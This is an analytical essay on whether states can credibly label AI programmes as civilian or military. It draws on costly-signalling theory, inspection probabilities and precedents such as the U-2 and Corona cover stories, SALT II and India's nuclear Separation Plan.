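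The barriers have since weakened, at least for AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes still had a leading role, but about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts had no declared state ownership. Many were young companies. The notices leave out secret purchases and contain little about how well the products work, so they are better evidence of who supplies the Chinese military than of how capable its AI is.

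Civilian AI can also be adapted for military use in another country. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists two demonstrated systems for military command, Defense Llama, from the American contractor Scale AI, and ChatBIT, which Chinese military researchers built. The developers of both started from Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta published for anyone to download. Meta's civilian label was accurate when it released the models, but it had little control over how others used them afterwards.

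Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that civilian research will suffer if officials cannot tell which advances matter to the military. Officials may then restrict all of them to be safe, by limiting publication, travel and the sale of hardware. American policy towards China fits this description fairly well. Protecting civilian research is also a reason for clearer separation, independent of preventing war.

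A Chinese analyst could draw similar conclusions about the United States. The Pentagon buys from most of the leading AI companies, and in January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. When Anthropic refused, he threatened to compel it. The analyst should also notice that Anthropic sued the government and won one of its two cases, but someone who already believed that American companies serve the state would probably pay more attention to the threat.

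### European law and research money

The European Union separates military from civilian AI by purpose. Its AI Act of 2024 exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private organisations. The EU's member states had insisted on keeping control over their own security.

The word "exclusively" matters most when a system has more than one use. If a company sells an image-recognition system to both an army and a police force, the company has to meet the Act's requirements. If an army lends a military system to a civilian rescue service after an earthquake, whoever uses it there has to make sure it complies, even if the loan is temporary. But if an army buys a civilian system and uses it only for defence, the Act does not cover that use, whether or not the system is modified.

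The Act therefore requires documents and safety checks for civilian systems but leaves military ones to national governments. A rival could learn something from the civilian paperwork but nothing about the exempt systems, which the Act does not require anyone to list publicly. The exemption might also encourage a company to build a military-only version of a product to avoid the cost of complying. That would be separation by model, but its purpose would not be reassurance.

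The EU divides its research money in a similar way. Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, may fund only work focused on civil applications. A separate European Defence Fund, with nearly €8 billion over the same period, pays for military research and development. This line is about as clear as any large government has drawn in law and budget, but it depends on a project's aim when the EU funds it. Horizon researchers can work on a dual-use technology such as drone navigation if their goal is civilian, and a defence company can later build on what they publish.

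European governments are now less attached to the civil-only rule. In January 2024 the European Commission set out options for supporting dual-use research, from small changes to dropping the rule in parts of the next programme. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine and growing doubts about American protection, many officials thought that separating civilian from military research wasted scarce money and talent. In 2025 the Commission proposed letting a Horizon fund for start-ups back companies with defence products, and opening Horizon Europe's successor, which starts in 2028, to dual-use research. Many universities have objected, partly because they fear security rules would make international collaboration harder.

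### Whether any major power has a separate programme

The AI in weapons comes closest to being fully separate from civilian AI. Most of the drones, combat vehicles and naval vessels that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list come from defence companies or armed forces, such as Kratos in the United States, AVIC in China and ZALA Aero in Russia. The software in these weapons is separate from commercial chatbots, even if its developers used tools from civilian research.

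No major power is publicly known to train its most capable general-purpose models from the start in a programme devoted to destructive uses. The Pentagon has its own networks, contracts and versions of models, but private companies carry out the expensive initial training and also sell the resulting models to civilians. China's military has its own institutes and also buys from private suppliers. The EU has separate rules and budgets for military and civilian AI, but it does not run a military programme that trains large general-purpose models.

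Such a programme could exist in secret, since governments rarely announce their most sensitive weapons work. But it would need many advanced chips and skilled people, and the Pentagon's efforts to buy commercial models suggest that it has nothing better of its own for most purposes. Generous and colleagues proposed a dedicated AI organisation in the weapons laboratories, which suggests that they did not think the United States had one in 2025. A smaller programme that fine-tunes copies of commercial models would be much easier to hide.

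## What makes a label believable

A rival learns little from an announcement that a data centre is civilian, because a government with a secret weapons programme would announce the same thing. A label is believable only if it is harder for a cheating state to display than for an honest one. Governments have sometimes achieved this by tying a label to a physical difference that limits what a machine can do. They have also used scientific labels to disguise spying, and have planned real experiments to make the disguise convincing.

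### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars use the term "cheap talk" for statements a speaker can make without giving anything up, such as private diplomatic assurances. Patell and Guest think these still have some value. If officials emphasise the same aims year after year, a rival gets some evidence of their priorities, and regular meetings help a government find out whether the rival believes its assurances. But a state's assurances are worth less the more it could gain by lying.

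Costly signals give better evidence. Patell and Guest sort them by four kinds of cost, following the political scientist Kai Quek. The kinds differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Standard example | Possible use for an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would embarrass a leader who broke it | A pledge or law that a site will do no military work |
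| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | The money spent on mobilising troops | Building a second data centre to keep military work apart |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's country | Paying two sets of staff every year |
| Reducible | At once, but good behaviour recovers some of the cost | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if the state goes to war as it threatened | Keeping chips in another country, which could seize them if the state broke its promise |

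### Why an aggressive state would pay too

Separation mostly imposes sunk and installment costs, since the state has to pay for extra buildings and staff whatever it does later. Patell and Guest's models imply that such costs would do little to reassure a rival if the prize were a decisive strategic advantage. Restrained and aggressive states both want to avoid an attack while they are developing AI, but the aggressive state has more reason to avoid one because it would also lose the chance to dominate.

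Suppose that either kind of state would lose 15 in a war, and that dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive state but nothing to a restrained one. The rival will attack unless it sees the signal. A restrained state would give up at most 15 to send the signal, because that is all it would save by avoiding war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 115, because it would avoid the war and also gain dominance. Any signal that required a large enough sacrifice to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one, so the rival learns nothing from seeing either of them send it.

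Tying hands could work better because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its promise. If the penalty were more than 100, even an aggressive state would keep its promise. The rival could then rely on the promise, even though it still could not tell which kind of state it faced.

It is hard to find a penalty that large. Voters might forgive a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their country gained from it, and other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them. A law could also have gaps. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill that would have made the president consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A quick attack by autonomous weapons might not have met that definition.

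Reducible costs do not depend on anyone's willingness to punish a leader. A state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the state attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips, so the state would have to strike both countries at once. But Patell and Guest warn that advanced AI might make its owner so rich that losing the chips would hardly matter.

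They do find one situation in which a penalty would reveal a state's intentions. The aggressive state would have to prefer an early war both to paying the penalty and to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it feared that its rival would catch up. With the numbers above, this would require a penalty of at least 115 and an aggressive state that expected to lose at least 15 by leaving its advantage unused.

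A rival is easier to reassure if it doubts that the other state will gain a decisive advantage. With the attack threshold of 0.15 from the earlier example, a rival that was certain of the advantage could tolerate at most a 15 per cent chance that the other state would misuse it. If the rival thought the advantage was only 50 per cent likely, it could tolerate up to a 30 per cent chance of misuse, and at 25 per cent likely, up to 60 per cent. Fairly weak evidence of good intentions might then be enough. A rival that expected to catch up in five years would also need reassurance only for that long.

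The aggressive state's doubt about achieving dominance helps less. If it had a one-in-ten chance of dominance, it would still give up as much as 25 to send the signal (10 for that chance and 15 for avoiding war), while the restrained state would give up at most 15.

In these models, the signal places the same burden on both kinds of state. An inspection places a greater burden on a state with something to hide, because that state must either risk discovery or spend resources to conceal it.

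### How much an inspection could change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much an inspection could change a rival's belief about a programme. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a programme is hostile. Out of 1,000 programmes that looked like this one, the rival would expect 200 to be hostile and 800 benign.

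The rival's satellites now detect a large training run at a site that does both military and civilian work. If 90 per cent of the 200 hostile programmes and 80 per cent of the 800 benign ones would carry out such a run, then 180 hostile and 640 benign programmes would do so. The chance that this programme is hostile is therefore 180 out of 820, or about 22 per cent. The rival has learned almost nothing, because nearly every advanced programme trains large models.

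The same method gives the effect of a clean inspection at a separate civilian site.

| What the rival sees | Probability if hostile | Probability if benign | Belief that the programme is hostile | Compared with the 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 20% | Above |
| A large training run at a mixed site | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% | Above |
| A clean inspection that is hard to cheat | 0.3 | 0.95 | 7% | Below |
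| A clean inspection that is easy to cheat | 0.9 | 0.95 | 19% | Above |

With these numbers, the inspection brings the rival below the threshold only if a hostile state would fail it at least a third of the time. That depends largely on where the state did its hostile work. A state that needed the inspected site, perhaps because it had no other site with enough chips, would run a serious risk of discovery, but one with a large closed military site could move the work there and pass nearly every time. The rival would then learn hardly anything new from a second clean visit.

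Even the strict inspection would not reassure a very suspicious rival. A rival that thought there was a 50 per cent chance the programme was hostile would still put the chance at 24 per cent after a clean result.

Honest states also take a risk by agreeing to inspection. In the strict version, a benign programme fails one time in twenty, perhaps because the inspectors misunderstand something or the records are incomplete. A failure would raise the rival's belief from 20 to about 78 per cent. Before letting inspectors in, a government might reasonably want a way to explain odd findings.

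### Spy programmes with scientific labels

The United States used a civilian scientific label to disguise the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that it flew over the Soviet Union from 1956. According to a once-secret CIA history (1992), the plane's name was also part of the disguise. In July 1955, two Air Force officers looked through the list of official aircraft types. They could not call the plane a bomber, fighter or transport, and did not want to reveal that it was for reconnaissance, so they chose "utility", which the U stands for.

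Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA, chose weather research as the cover story. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the civilian agency that became NASA in 1958, would say that the plane was studying the upper atmosphere. Bissell's staff began work on the story in February 1956. The timing was awkward because the Air Force had just used weather research to explain hundreds of camera-carrying balloons it had sent towards the Soviet Union and China, and the Soviets had displayed captured cameras in Moscow.

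The U-2's label as a weather research plane took little effort to create. A press release in May 1956 announced studies of the jet stream and cosmic rays at up to 55,000 feet, though the plane could fly at 72,000. The first U-2 unit was publicly named as a weather reconnaissance squadron. Two of the government's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, suggested the bolder approach of admitting to the flights if a plane came down and explaining that the United States was guarding against surprise attack. Officials put the idea aside and never returned to it.

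Soviet forces shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960. According to a photo caption from NASA (2009), the agency issued a statement about a weather plane whose pilot had reported oxygen trouble. On 6 May it showed reporters a U-2 with fresh NASA markings and an invented serial number. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that his government had the pilot and the spying equipment. According to another NASA caption, the Soviets had certainly not believed the weather-plane story once U-2s began crossing their territory.

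Some of the U-2's civilian status was real, though. President Eisenhower thought sending military aircraft over the Soviet Union would be too provocative, so he gave the job to the CIA and an unarmed plane. Air Force pilots had to resign and become civilians before flying it. Eisenhower wanted this organisational separation partly to reduce the risk of war, but the Soviet Union objected to what the plane was doing, which the separation did not change.

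Eisenhower had also tried openness. In July 1955, while Lockheed was still developing the U-2, he offered to let the Soviet Union photograph American military sites from the air if the United States could photograph Soviet ones. Khrushchev rejected this "Open Skies" plan almost at once. A state may turn down the chance to inspect others if it would have to accept inspections itself.

The cover for Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, was more elaborate. Corona had begun inside a larger Air Force satellite project, but the press had already identified that project as military reconnaissance, so planners decided to disguise Corona. Their plan of December 1958, since released by the National Reconnaissance Office, describes how the Pentagon's research agency divided the project into two series with different names and rockets (NRO 1958). One remained openly linked with reconnaissance,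 while the other, Discoverer, would hide Corona by appearing to be a set of experiments in space technology.

The planners expected curious observers and prepared evidence for them:

- Three flights would carry animals (mice on two of them and a primate on the third), with two more vehicles in reserve. The press could watch these launches.
- The satellites with cameras would look the same from outside as the others, so it would not matter if someone saw them.
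- Officials would explain the orbit over the poles, which took the satellites across the Soviet Union, as a safety measure. Rockets launched eastwards from the California base would have flown over populated land.
- A secret workshop at Lockheed would ask colleagues for data on a mixture of real and fictitious projects, so that they would guess wrongly about its work.

At least one animal flight went ahead. Discoverer 3 took off with four mice in June 1959 but failed to reach orbit. Corona satellites went on to photograph the Soviet Union until 1972.

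Discoverer closely matches Patell and Guest's argument about sunk costs. The animal flights were real, and each used up an expensive rocket, but the photographs were worth much more to the United States than a few rockets. The case also shows that a government can use separate, labelled programmes to deceive, since the openly military series helped make Discoverer look harmless.

The Soviet Union also later hid biological weapons work behind a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Cases like these do not show how often labels are false, because people remember exposed false labels and seldom notice true ones. But they give a government good reason not to rely on a scientific name, a civilian agency or even a real experiment.

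### Labels tied to what a machine can do

Arms control negotiators have sometimes avoided the problem of trust by basing a label on visible features. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, capped heavy bombers and long-range missile launchers. Both sides also had aircraft that resembled bombers but did other jobs, such as refuelling, so each needed to know that the other's tankers were not extra bombers.

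The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, exempted a plane of a bomber type from its limit only if the plane had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features indicating that it could not do a bomber's job. The other side had to be able to check these features with its own satellites and other intelligence. Removing the bomb bay might have been enough, but painting "tanker" on the side would not. To cheat, a country would then have had to rebuild the plane, which would have taken time and might have shown up in satellite photographs.

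The Soviet Union agreed to make such changes to 31 Myasishchev tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The US Senate never approved the treaty, so the six-month period never began, although both governments observed the main limits for several years.

The negotiators accepted weaker labels in some cases, apparently because changing a whole fleet would have been too expensive. Existing heavy bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those that did, and the difference did not have to affect what they could carry. To mark some B-52s as cruise missile carriers, the Americans added small, distinctive fairings where the wings joined the body. The treaty also exempted the existing form of the Soviet Tu-142, a submarine-hunting version of a heavy bomber, without requiring any functional difference.

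For missiles, the treaty often used a simpler rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, so nobody had to look inside each one. A similar rule for AI would treat every copy of a model as military once any version had shown destructive capability. This rule would be hard to evade by relabelling, but it would probably classify many of the strongest commercial models as military.

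Functional differences are harder to find in AI because software can change without altering anything a satellite can see. Hardware may offer a few. A data centre without fast connections between its chips would be badly suited to training a very large model, whoever owned it. But it could still run a dangerous model trained elsewhere, so the lack of fast connections would be evidence only about what the centre could train.

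Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", a speculative idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. These would be weapons with built-in locks that let them fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version would shut down if its location showed that it had crossed a border, so it would not have to determine who had started a war. A rival would need to be confident that the owner could not remove the locks and was not building unlocked replacements. Locked weapons would also have to make up a large share of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with the rest. To cheat, a state would have to defeat the locks or build a second arsenal in secret, and either would be far harder than breaking a promise.

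### Conventional warheads on Trident missiles

An American plan to put conventional warheads on Trident missiles ran into trouble because a rival could see no functional difference between those missiles and the nuclear ones. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed fitting conventional warheads to two of the nuclear missiles on each Trident submarine, so that the president could hit an urgent target, such as a meeting of terrorist leaders, anywhere in the world within about an hour.

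To a Russian radar operator, a conventional Trident would have looked the same as a nuclear one. In terms of the earlier calculation, the launch would have been equally probable with either warhead, so seeing it would not have changed the operator's belief about which one the missile carried. Moscow's judgement would have depended on whether it trusted what Washington said. Vladimir Putin warned that year that such a launch could provoke a full-scale nuclear response.

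Supporters replied that the United States could warn Russia beforehand, and that nobody would begin a nuclear war with one or two missiles. These were reasonable points, since a radar operator could see the number of missiles. Congress still refused to pay for deployment, largely because members feared a mistake. Nobody tested whether Russia would have trusted the label, so the case is evidence of what American legislators expected.

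The Pentagon later turned to weapons that glide to their targets on a lower, flatter path than ballistic missiles, partly because a rival could tell the two apart in flight. But gliders can change direction, so a country that correctly identified one might still not know where it was going.

### What AI labels would cost a cheat

Confidence-building measures are steps that states take to reduce uncertainty about one another, such as setting up the hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, suggests exploring several for military AI, mainly to prevent accidents and misunderstandings between armed forces. Like a civilian label, these measures depend on states believing one another, although they would not prove that a data centre was civilian.

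One idea is to mark autonomous drones, ships and vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals that indicate how much they can decide for themselves. CNAS compares this with a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. But the pilot is showing real missiles, while a marking is separate from the software it describes, so a military could cheaply apply a false marking, or change the software later without changing the marking. Even an accurate marking could mislead a foreign officer, because operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, and the officer would know much less about them.

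Compliance with rules of behaviour would be harder to fake. States could agree on how autonomous systems should act when they met, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for warships in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance or fires first, even if they cannot see its code. A state that planned to cheat would have to follow the rules until it was ready to break them, and breaking them would expose it. A state may accept that exposure if the first violation brings a large advantage. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and risking attack, and the rules collapsed.

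States could also declare some areas off-limits to autonomous systems. A state that cheated would then risk someone spotting its drones there, but honest states would lose surveillance of the area and might seem to weaken their claims to disputed territory.

A country could break a promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches with almost no risk of being caught, because outsiders cannot watch its launch procedures. CNAS thinks other states would also lose little if one cheated, since most would sign only if they already intended to keep human control. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in November 2024. Their statement could be useful even if it is not strong evidence of what either country would do.

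*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop about general-purpose models that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley. The participants favoured voluntary measures that governments or companies could adopt quickly and change easily. Such measures make it easier for wary states to begin, but also for a cheat to join and leave. The first two columns below list the workshop's proposals, and the third gives the likely burden on a state that wanted to fake compliance.

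| Measure | What it would involve | Cost to a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | A direct line for emergencies involving AI | Almost none, since it could lie over the line |
| Incident sharing | Reports of AI failures and misuse | Low: it could leave out the revealing ones |
| Model and system cards | Published descriptions of a model's abilities and risks | Low, unless outsiders could test the model |
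| Watermarks and content provenance | Marks or records that show where AI-made material came from | Low: it could leave them off military work |
| Sharing datasets and tests | Common material for checking models | Some loss of secrets, though it could hold back the most sensitive material |
| Joint exercises | Officials and experts practise a crisis together, or test a model for dangerous behaviour | Low for a practice crisis; higher for a model test, because testers might find what it was hiding |

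Shoker and colleagues note that companies are often willing to share safety research because they can do so without revealing how to make a model perform better. This makes some of the measures easier to start, but it also lets a company take part without disclosing much about its most capable systems.

Joint testing of a model would be the hardest of these to fake. But a state could still prepare a harmless-looking version for the testers with little effort, unless they could check it against the data centre's workload records.

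## What nuclear programmes show about separating civilian from military work

Governments have spent about eighty years trying to keep civilian nuclear work apart from weapons. India is the closest precedent for labelled AI programmes, because it already had nuclear weapons when it listed some of its facilities as civilian. Listing them brought India foreign fuel and opened more of its reactors to inspectors, but it gave Pakistan little reason to feel reassured. In Iraq and Iran, attackers bombed sites that were officially civilian and under inspection.

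### Two uses for the same machines

Only about 0.7 per cent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Fuel for a typical power reactor is about 4 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs roughly 90 per cent.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes at the beginning. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the useful kind. Removing 825 of the heavier atoms leaves those 7 among 175, which is enough for reactor fuel. Removing another 167 leaves 7 among 8, which is close to weapons grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but a country that can make its own reactor fuel has the machines to enrich uranium for a bomb, and once it has made the fuel it has done well over half the work.

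Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. Any reactor that contains ordinary uranium turns some of it into plutonium. An operator who wants electricity leaves the fuel in for a long time, while one who wants the best plutonium for weapons takes it out early. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium, which can go into another reactor or into a warhead.

Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) add the nuclear material a plant received to its opening stock, subtract what it sent out and compare the result with the amount measured at the plant. They also use cameras and seals because the measurements are imprecise. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, and the agency assumes that a state could make its first bomb with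 8 kilograms.

### Safe and dangerous activities in 1946

In early 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If nations merely promised not to build bombs, their rivals could rely only on good faith.

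The panel first tried to design an inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Guarding one enrichment plant of the kind then in use would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the operators and might not recognise a new method. Above all, the panel blamed national rivalry. If every country ran its own dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and have a reason to start a secret programme.

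The panel therefore sorted activities by what they made physically possible, whatever the operator intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed an activity as dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small changes, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning it into a weapon. By this test, uranium mining was dangerous, while medical tracers and small research reactors were safe. The panel was less sure about power reactors that used "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with other material to make it unsuitable for bombs. It accepted these reactors as safe under some supervision, because a state that seized the fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

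*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international agency run all the dangerous nuclear activities and leave the rest to nations and companies. This would make violations much easier to recognise, because any nation that opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules. Inspectors would not have to work out what the mine was for, as they do under ordinary inspection.

Labels such as "civilian" and "military" usually describe purpose, and the panel thought inspectors could not police distinctions of that kind. Its scheme was never tried. The United States took a revised version to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects national programmes instead of owning the dangerous parts of them.

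The panel also correctly expected the line between safe and dangerous to move. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which undermined the idea that denaturing could make plutonium safe. The panel had described American enrichment plants as huge and said they used a lot of power, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges now enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity, in buildings that are much easier to hide.

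### India's Separation Plan

India used a civilian nuclear programme to build its bomb. Canada had supplied a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which lets such a reactor run on natural uranium. Both countries intended their help for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from CIRUS in a 1974 test that it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 its guidelines barred nuclear sales to countries in India's position unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused, and in 1998 it tested weapons openly.

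In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way to resume nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection, and the United States would try to change its own laws and the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Both governments accepted that the deal was not meant to limit India's weapons.

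India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) set out the resulting Separation Plan in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* and acknowledged that separation was difficult. India was the only nuclear-armed state that had not begun with a dedicated military programme, so its weapons work was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme".

Indian officials decided which nuclear facilities were civilian by asking whether inspection would harm national security. They left a facility off the civilian list if it stood inside a larger strategic site, even if it normally did no strategic work. They did not treat a reactor as civilian just because it supplied the public grid. India alone would decide how to classify each facility, including any reactors it built later.

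| Facilities | On the civilian list? | Open to inspection under the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 power reactors | Yes | Yes, in stages up to 2014 |
| 8 other power reactors | No | No |
| 2 fast breeder reactors | No | No |
| Reprocessing plant at Tarapur | Yes | Only during certain periods of operation |
| 3 heavy-water plants | Yes | No |
| 9 research institutes | Yes | No |

The plan raised the share of India's conventional nuclear capacity under safeguards from 19 to 65 per cent. The figure of 14 reactors out of 22 slightly overstates the plan's effect, because inspectors already had access to four of the 14 and would have had access anyway to another two that Russia was building. As the Congressional Research Service noted, the deal added eight, half of the 16 that would otherwise have stayed closed to inspectors.

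American negotiators wanted safeguards on every Indian reactor that produced electricity, or else an end to India's production of material for weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), a research organisation in Washington. They got neither, but the IAEA still approved a safeguards agreement in 2008, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India a waiver from its rules.

A rival also could not treat India's civilian label as unconditional. India promised to keep its civilian facilities under safeguards permanently, but reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped arriving. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that India could not withdraw imported items from safeguards on its own, but had made safeguards on its home-built reactors depend on an assured supply of fuel.

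### Facilities that fitted neither label

*The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* (Robertson and Carlson, 2016) showed that India's separation plan had produced three categories of facilities instead of two: civilian under safeguards, civilian outside safeguards, and military. The connections between the three were hard for outsiders to follow.

The reprocessing plant at Tarapur shows how the civilian and military categories could overlap. India agreed to inspection there in "campaign" mode, so safeguards apply only while the plant is handling safeguarded fuel. When that batch is finished, the operators can use the same equipment on other fuel with no inspectors present. The heavy-water plants raise a similar problem, because heavy water from a civilian plant can go into a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs.

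Robertson and Carlson objected that India's agreement with the IAEA left India some ways to use safeguarded items to produce unsafeguarded material. They wanted India to give these up and to put the sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous inspection. *India's Nuclear Safeguards* (Carlson 2018) went further and described an "unverified grey zone" between the military and civilian material. Carlson thought inspectors could not rule out that safeguarded material benefited the weapons programme.

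An Indian journal article, *Critical Analysis of India's Safeguards Agreement INFCIRC/754*, disputes this, arguing that the negotiators examined every aspect of the safeguards to make sure that India could not use safeguarded items for unsafeguarded work. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a state can keep all safeguarded plutonium out of its bombs and still gain from safeguarded equipment or imported fuel.

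### Whether imported fuel helped the weapons programme

The main criticism of the deal was that fuelling India's civilian reactors with foreign uranium would leave more Indian uranium for bombs. India was short of uranium in 2006, and its power reactors competed with its weapons programme for the supply. Inspectors would find nothing wrong, because none of the imported uranium would have gone to the military.

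Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) tried to estimate the deal's effect in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*. India needed about 475 tonnes of its own uranium a year but mined less than 300, and the stockpile covering the gap would run out by 2007. Once the deal was fully in force, India could import about 300 tonnes a year for the reactors under safeguards. It could then run a power reactor outside safeguards part of the time to make weapons-grade plutonium, if the refuelling machines could work much faster than normal. Mian and colleagues thought this might yield 60 to 100 kilograms a year. At 5 kilograms a bomb, that would be enough for 12 to 20 bombs a year, compared with about six from the two reactors India was already using to make plutonium for weapons.

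K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, saw the same opportunity. He recommended labelling as many power reactors as possible civilian and running them on imported fuel, so that India could save its own uranium for weapons and build its arsenal faster.

Some of the estimates weakened the case against the deal. Opening eight more reactors to inspectors would reduce India's yearly output of uninspected reactor-grade plutonium by about a third. The largest potential source of new weapons material was a breeder reactor under construction at Kalpakkam, which could produce about 130 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. India would have kept inspectors out of that reactor with or without the deal.

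In *Atoms for War?*, Tellis (2006) made the most detailed case for the deal. He argued that weapons needed only a small share of India's uranium, and that its reserves could supply the largest arsenal anyone could reasonably imagine. He attributed the shortage to a lack of mines and mills, and noted that India was already building more. He also objected that the substitution argument, taken seriously, would require a country to stop all trade with India, because even selling it oil would free some uranium.

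Tellis was right that no trade is completely neutral, but the size of the effect matters. Imported uranium directly frees domestic uranium for weapons, whereas imported oil does so only indirectly. His argument about India's intentions was stronger. Critics warned that India's output might rise from between six and ten bombs a year to several dozen, and Tellis replied that India had never built as many weapons as it could.

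He has been closer to right on that point. Outside estimates put India's arsenal at perhaps 40 to 50 warheads in 2006 and about 180 by early 2025, an increase of roughly seven a year. This is fairly weak evidence that the deal made no difference, because nobody knows how many India would have built without it. If uranium had stayed scarce, the government might have had to choose between bombs and electricity. Warhead counts also leave out plutonium that India has produced but not put into weapons.

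Both sides' larger promises have proved less reliable. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, complained in a 2006 statement published by CSIS, another Washington research organisation, that India had got nearly everything it wanted while the American gains were mostly speculative. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* reports that in 2007 the Indian prime minister called a target of 20 gigawatts by 2020 "modest". Supporters expected a large expansion of nuclear power, but India had only about 8 gigawatts in 2024.

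### How the labels looked from Pakistan

India separated its civilian and military nuclear facilities to get fuel and technology, so the plan shouldn't be judged only by whether it reassured Pakistan. But Pakistan had the most reason to care which Indian facilities made weapons, so its likely response is the best available test of the labels.

Ahmed (2017), in *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*, argued that Pakistani planners have to consider everything India keeps outside safeguards, whatever India calls it. That included about 5 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium already separated from used fuel. India wanted this as fuel for breeder reactors, but at 8 kilograms a bomb it would be enough for more than 600 bombs. Ahmed accepted that India might use only its weapons-grade material, but a cautious Pakistani planner would still have to allow for the larger number, which gives Pakistan a justification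 for building up its own stocks.

Pakistan has also used India's closed facilities as a reason to hold up talks on a treaty to end the production of material for weapons. It had other motives, because India already had a larger nuclear industry and a freeze on production would have left Pakistan behind. Pakistan would probably have wanted an argument against the treaty even if India's facilities had not been labelled.

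The breeder reactor at Kalpakkam shows how loosely the labels "civilian" and "military" can be applied. Anil Kakodkar, who ran India's Department of Atomic Energy in 2006, insisted that the breeder programme "just cannot be put on the civilian list", because India needed it for both energy and deterrence. When the reactor started a sustained chain reaction in April 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called this a step in India's "civil nuclear journey", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *India hits nuclear breakthrough with successful test of prototype fast breeder reactor* (2026). The government's account in Asianet Newsable's *India's PFBR achieves first criticality in major nuclear milestone* (2026) credited the programme with strengthening "strategic capabilities" in nuclear technology. "Strategic" may only have meant important, but it was the Separation Plan's usual word for weapons work.

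The Kalpakkam reactor may spend its whole life producing electricity, and none of this means that India is making bombs there. To find out, a foreign observer would need to know what happened to the plutonium that formed in the uranium around the reactor's core, which can't be learned from either label.

### The American line between power and weapons

The United States built its weapons programme first and kept commercial power mostly separate from it. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered extracting plutonium for new warheads from the spent fuel of commercial power stations. Power companies did not want the public to associate them with bombs, and opponents of nuclear proliferation thought the plan would set a terrible example. In 1982 Congress banned making nuclear explosives with plutonium from commercial spent fuel.

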